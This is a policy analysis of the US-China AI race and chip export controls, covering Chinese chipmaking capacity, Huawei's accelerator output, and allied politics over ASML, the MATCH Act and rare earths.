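If p is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 4p to the United States and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Holding back is better when p is above one half. If winning the race alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would be worth 4p + 1, which is always more than 4p, so the United States should race whatever it expects China to do. Much of the dispute between Katzke and Futerman and people who want to race is therefore over whether winning alone is better than a mutual halt.

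Inspections would make restraint safer. If they caught Chinese cheating early enough to raise the US payoff from 0 to 0.5, holding back would be better whenever p was above one third. A lead in chips also makes restraint safer for the United States, which could catch up quickly after a Chinese breach. But it makes restraint riskier for China, which would find it harder to recover if the United States cheated. Chan's and McGuire's remarks fit this pattern.

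Supporters of the lead can answer that chips matter under deterrence too. The United States has so much more compute than China that it could lose a large data centre and carry on, while a similar loss would seriously set China back. But if Beijing saw that small acts of sabotage achieved little, it might threaten larger ones, so the US advantage could make a crisis worse.

The deterrence view gives up the aim behind the conversion condition, which is a lead that one side can use to dominate. It still assumes that huge amounts of compute produce very powerful AI, because otherwise nobody would risk a war over a data centre. It doesn't need the supply or alliance conditions to hold against China, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want more chip factories in the United States in case China attacks Taiwan. It does need the tracking condition, because they also want governments to keep AI chips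 away from terrorists and rogue states, and to account for chips as they do for the materials of nuclear weapons. The resolve condition matters in a different way, since Washington would have to restrain its own largest project.

### Spreading a technology through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions the race on other grounds. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through many industries, and often didn't invent the most advanced products. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes largely to its wider use of machine tools and its large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics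 and parts of the semiconductor industry in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy.

If AI is a technology of this kind, being six months ahead with the best model matters much less than how many firms, hospitals and government offices can use a good one. A government that agreed with Ding would put less effort into the frontier and more into training large numbers of people to apply AI. In a 2023 article he argued that China was much worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them, so he doesn't assume that China would win a contest over applying AI. Astral Codex Ten's essay on the race, by contrast, gives China the better chance in applications.

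The usual objection is that AI may not behave like electricity. It took about forty years after the first central power stations opened for American factories to get half their mechanical power from electric motors. AI that could do the work of engineers might help install itself, and if it could also improve its own successors, as Amodei expects, a short lead might matter before most businesses had adopted it. Ding's cases can't settle this because they involve technologies that couldn't do research.

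Another reply accepts Ding's argument but uses it to support the controls. China would need far more chips to put AI into every factory and serve millions of people all day than to train one system, so a shortage may hold back its adoption more than its research. Heim's point about total compute supports the same conclusion. Ding's view gives up conversion as Sullivan and Amodei understood it, and it does not depend on alliance, tracking or resolve. But if widespread use is what counts, the supply condition could matter more than it does in a race for the best model.

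## How far China can make its own advanced AI chips

All four policy instruments depend on the supply condition, which is that China can't make enough good AI chips of its own. Chinese companies already design and build useful accelerators, but it is unclear how many they can make and how quickly they can increase production. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), an overview from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, finds that the supply chain is improving but that lithography equipment and memory are especially hard bottlenecks.

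### Printing 7-nanometre chips with DUV

SMIC makes advanced processors with immersion DUV machines from ASML, which shine light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a film of water. The narrowest line such a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

R = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can push down to about 0.28 with great effort. For immersion DUV, with an aperture of 1.35, that gives about 40 nanometres. For an EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, it gives about 11. The finest wires in a "7-nanometre" chip are about 20 nanometres wide (the label is a trade name and doesn't measure any part of the chip), so EUV can print them in one go and DUV can't.

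SMIC gets around the limit with repeated patterning. In the simplest version, it prints every other line, etches them into the wafer, and then prints the lines in between. In another version, it prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls of film, which serve as the pattern for lines twice as dense. Doing this twice makes them four times as dense. TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV, so the method works. TSMC moved to EUV because finer chips need more of these extra steps.

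Each extra step takes time on machines that SMIC can't easily replace. If a layer needs three exposures, a machine finishes a third as many wafers of that layer per hour as it would with one exposure. The extra patterns must also line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and each added step can ruin the chip. If a process had 30 extra steps and each succeeded 99 per cent of the time, 74 per cent of chips would survive them (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74).

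Defects ruin a larger share of accelerators than of phone chips because accelerators are larger. In a simple standard model, the share of chips that work is e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. At a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82 per cent of one-square-centimetre phone processors would work, but only 27 per cent of 6.5-square-centimetre accelerators. A successful Huawei phone is therefore weak evidence that SMIC can make accelerators cheaply.

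SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips had reached almost 40 per cent, double that of a year earlier. SMIC's yields remain weaker than TSMC's, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. The same article cites JP Morgan's more recent estimate that a finished Ascend processor takes about eight months from the first step on the wafer, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. On that timing, accelerators that Huawei delivers in December 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started around April.

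Wafer supply is probably not Huawei's main constraint, though. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds about 80 chips of 650 square millimetres. If 30 per cent of them work, 20,000 wafers a month would produce about 5.8 million good processor chips a year. Even if every accelerator used two, that would be enough for 2.9 million accelerators, more than twice what Huawei seems on course to ship in 2026, and would take only a third of SMIC's estimated capacity that year.

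Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* puts more of the blame for Huawei's shortage on SMIC's failure to expand production at 7 and 6 nanometres. Huawei's AI chips also share SMIC's lines with its phone chips and those of other Chinese designers, so they may get less than a third of the capacity. But the article gives no wafer figures, and SemiAnalysis' estimate leaves a lot of room for lower yields.

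SMIC is in a worse position with finer chips. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that SMIC has used DUV to make chips with a smaller gate pitch (the spacing between transistors) than Intel's newest process, but at much higher cost and without the other benefits of a newer process. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that Chinese firms claim to be near 3 nanometres, but that most of their leading-edge production remains at about 7.

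### Chinese lithography machines

Chinese toolmakers have done well in etching, which removes material from a wafer, and deposition, which adds it. They now outsell the American firm KLA in both, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), but this is weak evidence of progress because KLA specialises in inspection equipment. Chinese toolmakers are much further behind in lithography.

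In July 2026 a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that China had started mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines. They are made by Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company without a website, which absorbed teams from the older toolmaker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). By comparison, ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025.

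China imports roughly 90 immersion machines each year, so twenty Chinese ones would replace less than a quarter of those even if they worked equally well. The source said the Chinese machines remained far from matching ASML's and needed more testing. JP Morgan's analysts made the same point about a "handful" of tools, since a factory needs machines that stay accurate and fast over thousands of wafers. HotHardware reports that the Chinese machines rely on important parts from abroad, mostly from Japan, so a stricter Japanese export policy could stop their production too.

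State media have given more attention to SMEE's dry lithography machine, which exposes wafers without the film of water used in immersion machines. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, quotes SMEE's claim that several of these machines have run at leading Chinese factories with an effective operating rate above 92 per cent and processed more than 10 million wafers in total. Even if that is true, they do little to relieve the shortage of machines for a chip's finest layers, because dry machines print coarser patterns than immersion ones and chipmakers use them for less demanding layers.

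China's EUV project is at a much earlier stage. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, by Jacobs, recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that scientists in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers helped build it through reverse engineering, using parts from older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at auction. It fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The optics were a particular weakness because the Changchun institute that makes them was some way behind Zeiss, ASML's supplier.

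The news since then fits the later date better. In October 2026 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing an EUV machine but didn't say when it would be ready, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Around the same time a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair but didn't switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports a claimed output of just over 15 watts, which Langdao may have measured where the light originates, before some of it is lost at the mirrors. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. Its light-source supplier, Cymer, took about six years to get from 11 watts to between 125 and 150, and Langdao expects to take another three to five years to bring its technology to market.

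As far as outsiders know, the Shenzhen machine doesn't use Langdao's source, so Langdao's slow progress doesn't prove that the state project is slow. But the state project faces the same difficulties. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a machine for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. He pointed out that Nikon and Canon, which long dominated lithography, never succeeded with EUV. Unlike the Chinese team, though, they had no working machine to copy.

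### Memory and the foreign stockpile

Huawei's AI chip production in 2026 is probably limited most by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the research institute Epoch AI calls the "binding constraint" in the near term. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even counting Chinese HBM, stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, and slower kinds of memory used as a substitute. With Chinese-made HBM alone, the figure could stay at around 1 per cent through 2028.

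If Huawei's real output is near the top of that estimate, as much as three-quarters of its compute in 2026 depends on something other than Chinese HBM. Some of that is a stockpile that Huawei can use only once. According to the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, Huawei imported all of the memory for its earlier chip, the Ascend 910C, and ordered the processor chips from TSMC through intermediaries, which TSMC's policy was meant to prevent. The post estimates that the stockpile has enough parts for 1.1 million 910Cs, which would have about as much computing power as 350,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

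Huawei shipped 812,000 accelerators in 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, almost 1.4 million in total. It must therefore have had more foreign parts than the post estimated, sold many other models, or already been getting many processors and memory stacks from Chinese factories. Outsiders could find out which by cutting open recently delivered chips.

CXMT is the Chinese company best placed to replace the foreign memory. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.71 billion yuan, more than seven times the figure a year earlier, which its chief executive attributed to new capacity and higher prices in a worldwide DRAM shortage (Global Times, 2026). CXMT therefore has plenty of money to invest in HBM. But it may choose to wait, because HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity, and ordinary DRAM prices are currently high. Beijing could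 still require it to make HBM sooner.

Huawei has responded by splitting its newest generation of chips into two versions. The Ascend 950PR, mainly for running finished models, uses memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, meant for training and more demanding work, moves 4.0 terabytes a second, against 4.8 for Nvidia's H200. The cheaper memory in the 950PR lets Huawei sell more chips without using up its fastest memory. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026) reports that Huawei designed the memory in both chips itself but has revealed little about its production. It adds that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and blamed tight supplies of components.

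### Bigger clusters and folded circuits

Huawei connects more chips to make up for not matching Nvidia's one for one, which it doesn't claim to do. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs by optical cable and performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That is about 1.7 times the compute of an Nvidia GB200 rack, but the system draws nearly four times as much power, so each calculation takes about 2.3 times the electricity. That is tolerable in China, which has electricity to spare, but it would put off customers elsewhere who can buy from Nvidia.

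In a question-and-answer session at its September conference, Huawei said it was deploying and testing a much larger cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950 cards (Huawei, 2026). Liao Heng, the chief scientist of its chip-design arm, expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and said they would need infrastructure on that scale. Six such clusters would take more than 1.5 million cards, more than Huawei is likely to ship in 2026. Better connections make weak chips more useful, but larger clusters need more chips, and Huawei is short of them.

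Huawei's other approach is LogicFolding, a circuit design that shortens the most important signal paths and packs transistors more densely. Huawei presents the design as part of a "tau law", under which the company would speed up chips by cutting signal travel time rather than by shrinking transistors. Tau (τ) is the time an electrical signal needs to settle, which for a wire is roughly its resistance multiplied by its capacitance. Both grow with the wire's length, so halving the length cuts the delay to about a quarter.

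The first chip to use the technique, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went into a Huawei phone in October 2026. Global Times (2026) reports Huawei's figures, including a 53.5 per cent increase in transistor density for the Kirin 9050 series. Independent tests would be more persuasive, and a phone chip doesn't show that Huawei can use the design in a chip several times larger. Huawei hopes to reach a density comparable to that of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, but TSMC plans to begin making chips of that class in 2028. Even if Huawei succeeds, it would be about three years behind on density and probably further behind on power consumption.

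Huawei has nonetheless brought forward the planned releases of two Ascend chips, the 960DT by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR by one quarter to the third quarter of that year, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. The table shows specifications collected by Tom's Hardware, converted into H100 equivalents. All the Ascend figures are Huawei's own, and those for the 980 are preliminary.

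| Chip | Release | Memory speed (TB/s) | H100 equivalents at 8 bits | H100 equivalents at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 960PR | late 2027 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 14.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 38.4 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Nvidia R200 (Rubin) | late 2026 | 19.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

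Under the US formula, which takes the highest score at any bit length, the 960PR would count as two H100s. That score is for 4-bit arithmetic, which few laboratories use to train models, so the 8-bit column is a better guide to training. The 960DT has about the same TPP as the H200, which came out a little over three years earlier. That gap agrees with Epoch's estimate that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. Tom's Hardware concludes that the 960DT will be half as fast as the H200, but it credits the H200 with twice the 8-bit speed that its TPP implies, probably by counting a shortcut that skips zeros.

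### How many chips Chinese companies sell

The market research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 per cent from a year earlier to 678,000, or 34 per cent of the market, while Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3, according to *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included smuggled ones.

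Huawei's shipments nearly doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but most of that growth probably came in the second half of 2025. If IDC's figures are comparable with the 2025 total of 812,000, Huawei shipped about 500,000 chips in that half, and shipments then rose by little more than a tenth in the first half of 2026. Given its unmet demand, Huawei would probably have grown faster if it could.

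TrendForce gives very different figures for market share. In December 2025 it expected Chinese chips to take about half of China's high-end market in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised its forecast to nearly 90 per cent and expected shipments by Chinese designers to rise more than 83 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Global Times gives the forecast as 5 million chips.

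Part of the difference is that TrendForce counts only high-end chips, while IDC may include the weaker Nvidia products that are legal to sell in China. TrendForce's figure is also a forecast for a full year in which Beijing was keeping out most H200s. The gap in volume is harder to explain. On IDC's count, companies other than Nvidia shipped at most 1.33 million accelerators in the first half, so Chinese designers would have to ship about 3.7 million in the second half, nearly three times as many, to reach 5 million. SMIC's eight-month production cycle makes that unlikely unless most of the wafers were already in production in the spring, so the two firms probably define an AI chip differently.

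The supply condition depends much more on how many chips Chinese companies make than on their market share. If Nvidia stopped selling in China, Chinese companies would have the whole market without making any more chips.

### From chips to H100 equivalents

Comparing Chinese chip output with Nvidia's requires a common unit. The usual method, described in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is to divide a chip's peak speed at 8 bits by the H100's. This gives the same answer as dividing their TPP scores if both chips reach their highest score at 8 bits, as the H100 and the Ascend 950 do but the Ascend 960PR does not. A rough calculation for Huawei in 2026 follows.

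1. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half. If the second half was the same, the year's total is 1.14 million.
2. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,000 × 8 = 8,000. The H100's is 15,832, which makes an Ascend 950 worth about 0.5 H100s.
3. If all of Huawei's accelerators were Ascend 950s, they would supply about 580,000 H100 equivalents.
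4. TrendForce's forecast for Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026, reported in UDN's *TrendForce：供應鏈尚須調校 增添Rubin延遲風險*, was 71 per cent Blackwell, 22 per cent Rubin and 7 per cent Hopper. Taking the B300 at 3.4 H100s, the R200 at 8.8 and the H200 at 1, the average Nvidia chip is worth 0.71 × 3.4 + 0.22 × 8.8 + 0.07 × 1 ≈ 4.4.
5. Nvidia doesn't publish how many of these chips it ships. If it ships 6 million, which is an assumption, they supply about 26.6 million H100 equivalents.

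Huawei's output would then be about 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's.

Several of these inputs could be wrong. Many of the chips Huawei shipped were probably older 910Cs. The CloudMatrix figures imply that a 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, or 0.79 of an H100, so Huawei's share would rise to 3.4 per cent if it shipped only 910Cs all year. If the second half was also 50 per cent better than the first, the share would be 4.2 per cent. Nvidia's volume matters as much. The original estimate becomes 3.3 per cent if Nvidia ships 4 million chips and 1.6 per cent if it ships 8 million. TrendForce warned in its April forecast that Rubin might arrive late, which would lower Nvidia's total somewhat. A reasonable range is 1.5 to 6 per cent, but Huawei would reach the top of it only if every assumption favoured it.

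The result agrees with Epoch's ceiling of 4 per cent, which makes it somewhat more credible because Epoch's estimate is based on memory supply rather than shipments. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites output of 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips in a year and puts their computing capacity below 1 per cent of what Huawei's American competitors produce. This share is lower partly because it leaves out Huawei's older chips and counts American companies besides Nvidia.

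Including chips from the other Chinese designers changes the answer more than any of this. If all 5 million chips in TrendForce's forecast were as good as an Ascend 950, they would amount to about 9.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Doubling IDC's first-half count of 1.33 million to estimate the full year gives 5 per cent on the same assumption. Both figures are probably too high, because many of the other Chinese accelerators are weaker than Huawei's.

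TPP also leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C's performance at 60 per cent of an H100's, not the 79 per cent implied by TPP, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire. TPP can also understate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of only about 2,400 (MUFG, *AI Chart Weekly 12 12 Chip Wars*, 2025), less than a third of the Ascend 950PR's. But the H20's memory is two and a half times as fast, so it may well write long answers faster than the 950PR, even though it reads long prompts more slowly.

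### Company claims and outside checks

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists in September 2026 that Ascend had passed Nvidia in China, according to the company's data. Huawei gave no figures, and IDC put Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year. Ascend may have passed Nvidia since then, given how few H200s Beijing let in.

Xu's more useful statement was that Huawei did not have "enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and so had no plan for a full international launch. This is more credible than the usual company claim to have sold out, because it meant giving up foreign customers whom both Huawei and Beijing want. The 60 per cent price rise supports his statement, as do remarks by SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, who described a prevailing industry view that chip capacity would be severely short in 2027 and that computing chips might remain short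 after the middle of 2028.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times has listed HBM, advanced packaging and manufacturing capacity as constraints on output, though it also quotes an industry figure who thinks the gap with the leading foreign chipmakers "is no longer wide". It cites a Chinese think tank's estimate that American companies supplied about 94 per cent of the world's AI chips by value in the first half of 2026 and Chinese companies 6 per cent. Chinese companies' share of compute would be lower than that, because their chips offer less compute for the money.

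Data centres offer another check, because outsiders can estimate their size without relying on the chipmaker's sales figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises Epoch's November 2026 estimate that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at another site in Inner Mongolia, which would have the arithmetic capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia B300s.

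A separate question is whether Chinese laboratories can train their best models on Chinese chips. Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, says it trained its large language model LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". ASICs are chips designed for one kind of work, unlike graphics processors such as Nvidia's. Meituan most likely meant Chinese chips, because Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon together sell 95 per cent of the accelerators in China that aren't graphics processors. But Meituan has not said which chip it used or who made it. Sugon, a Chinese computer company, says a cluster it switched on in July 2026 can support more than 100,000 cards and uses only Chinese-designed components.

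If Meituan's statement is true, it weakens the idea that Chinese developers can't do without Nvidia for training. It is little evidence about supply, because one company can train one model while the rest of the industry lacks chips. Bloomberg reported in September that leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still trained largely on Nvidia chips. Xu expects many to start training on the 950DT in 2027, once Huawei can deliver it in large numbers. He said the number that do so will depend on supply rather than persuasion.

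### Through 2028

McGuire's December 2025 report forecast that the gap between the best American and Chinese AI chips would grow. According to TrendForce's *U.S. Council*, the report estimated that it could reach 17 times by the second half of 2027. Huawei has since brought the Ascend 960 forward, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than that. McGuire is also a leading advocate of the controls. But Huawei's own schedule is consistent with a growing gap, since the Ascend 980, due in 2029, would have less than half the 8-bit speed of the Rubin chip that Nvidia is selling in 2026.

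Memory is the most likely source of surprise. Epoch expects Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow enough by 2030 to narrow the shortage, leaving the weakness of Huawei's processors as the main limit. If CXMT reached that level of production two years early, Huawei could use SMIC's spare wafer capacity and might increase its output several times over without any Chinese-made EUV machines. Chinese lithography would matter more in the 2030s, or sooner if ASML stopped selling to China or servicing the machines already there.

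Even a generous forecast leaves a large gap. Suppose Huawei ships 3 million Ascend 970s in 2028, more than two and a half times its likely 2026 accelerator volume, and Nvidia ships no more than the assumed 6 million chips, none better than the R200. Huawei would then supply 5.5 million H100 equivalents, about 10 per cent of Nvidia's 53 million. To reach half of Nvidia's output, it would need nearly 15 million Ascend 970s, each with twice as much memory as a 950DT. That is about thirteen times as many accelerators as it seems on course to ship in 2026.

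## Whether Washington and its allies will keep the controls in place

The forecast that Huawei will stay far behind Nvidia through 2028 assumes that Chinese chipmakers still can't buy EUV machines. The Dutch government could allow this by issuing a licence, and Washington could ease China's chip shortage much faster by approving more sales. The alliance and resolve conditions depend on politics, so either could fail even if Chinese factories make no progress.

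### What the toolmaking countries restrict

Dutch limits on ASML's sales to China began in 2019, when the government, under heavy US pressure, blocked the company's first sale of an EUV machine there at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy freely.

The October 2022 rule put American toolmakers at a disadvantage, because their Dutch and Japanese rivals could keep selling to the same customers. After months of American lobbying, the rivals' governments agreed in January 2023 to add their own limits. Japan's took effect that July and covered 23 kinds of equipment, including machines that clean, coat and etch wafers. The Dutch rules followed in September and covered ASML's newer immersion DUV models. A year later the Dutch government also took over licensing for two older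 immersion models, which Washington had begun to control on its own authority.

South Korea has relied mainly on US rules. When Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted Dutch and Japanese exporters, but not Korean ones, because the Netherlands and Japan had their own controls. South Korea's bigger worry is the memory factories that Samsung and SK hynix run in China, which need American tools and parts. At the end of 2025, Washington replaced the factories' open-ended permission to import these with yearly approvals.

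Allied rules are looser than American ones largely because they go by the type of machine, while US rules also consider the factory. An American company needs a licence to send almost any equipment to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. A Japanese company can send the same plant a cleaning machine without a licence if the machine isn't advanced enough to be on Japan's control list. The allies also allow more servicing. American engineers need a licence to work on an advanced Chinese production line, but a Dutch engineer can often repair an older ASML machine there. IO+ reports that more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories.

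Chinese purchases grew fastest while the allies were tightening their rules. The figures below are rounded and come from the companies' accounts, except for ASML's 2025 share, which comes from *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, ends its financial year in October.

| Year | ASML sales to China | Share of ASML's sales | Applied Materials sales to China | Share of Applied's sales |
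|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% | $7.3 billion | 28% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% | $7.2 billion | 27% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% | $10.1 billion | 37% |
| 2025 | €9.5 billion | 29% | $8.5 billion | 30% |

(IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives ASML's 2025 share as 33 per cent, probably because that figure counts new machines but not servicing.)

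China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from roughly a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than two-fifths the year after. The House select committee on China calculated that the five largest toolmakers, which also include Lam Research and KLA, sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022.

Some of that was ordinary growth, since China was building many factories for older chips. But buyers also had months of warning before each new rule, and they stocked up. ASML's sales to China more than doubled in 2023, the year the Dutch government announced its limits and brought them into force.

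### The Dutch case against the MATCH Act

In November the Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to copy American tool controls. The government told POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, during a visit to Beijing, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters that his government's focus was "on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed".

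Critics usually estimate that the bill would cost ASML $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in servicing revenue, but IO+ reports that up to $9 billion of Chinese sales could be at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up Chinese work on competing machines. Some critics add that without servicing, Chinese chipmakers might take apart the machines they have and copy them. The Shenzhen EUV team has already done this with older machines, so a servicing ban might encourage copying that is already happening.

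John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee, argues that ASML has a commercial reason to accept the bill because Beijing will use the company's machines to build a Chinese industry that eventually pushes ASML out of the market. He may be right about Beijing's aim, but ASML would give up billions now to avoid a loss that may not come until the 2030s.

The money matters less than it did, though, because ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 36 per cent two years earlier, and chipmakers elsewhere are short of capacity. The Dutch government's stronger objection is about who decides on the controls. IO+ reports criticism in the Netherlands that the government has let Washington push it around for years while American companies keep getting exemptions. Critics cite Nvidia, which Washington allowed to sell the H200 to China in return for a quarter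 of the proceeds. After that deal, it is hard to tell a Dutch minister that national security requires ASML to give up a similar sale.

ASML would probably obey if the bill became law, because it depends on American parts and customers. European companies faced a similar choice when Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018. The European Union made it illegal for them to comply, but many large ones left Iran anyway rather than risk losing the American market. China has now made obeying riskier. IO+ reports that under decrees Beijing adopted this year, a foreign company that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment, so ASML could be penalised in one country or the other.

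The bill also leaves Washington room to avoid acting against foreign toolmakers. As Zhang describes it, the Senate text would require the Commerce Department to act only once diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would materially harm national security. A reluctant department could argue that talks were still going on.

### Allied users and Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Washington used export controls in a way that directly hurt its allies. The Commerce Department's licence requirement for Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, covered every foreign person, including foreign citizens living in the United States. The department reportedly acted because a preview of the most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The department authorised release to some trusted partners,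 but Anthropic's other customers had no contractual remedy.

Woodward and Rogoyski, two British academics, conclude that a country that produces the best AI models can withdraw access to them within days, even from allies. They don't think most countries can respond by training their own. The cost of building a leading model rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware, and pool resources with their neighbours.

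They also recommend keeping open-weight models in reserve. Anyone can download these and run them without the developer's permission, so neither Washington nor Anthropic could switch them off. But Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026. On a simulated company network, it completed an attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. A government that had lost access to the closed models might still accept that gap.

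This affects the alliance condition indirectly. The Dutch and Japanese governments limit their companies' sales partly to protect an American lead in AI. If they can't rely on sharing that lead, they have less reason to keep those limits. Woodward and Rogoyski don't speak for any government, and Dutch ministers objected to the MATCH Act for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. But an American negotiator who asks for new limits on tools will now find it harder to promise the allies something in return.

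### Rare earths and the bargain of 2025

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It also produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Some chipmakers use gallium in place of silicon.

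According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Beijing tightened its controls in three steps. In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths. That October it broadened the rare-earth rules, which would have required a Chinese licence even for some goods made abroad that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule does with American technology.

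Days before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often buy through a subsidiary that was not listed by name. The new rule automatically covered any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed firms. Stakes were added together, so a company owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 20 per cent by another was covered, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. Control alone did not count, so a company was outside the rule if a listed firm appointed most of its board but owned only 49 per cent of its shares.

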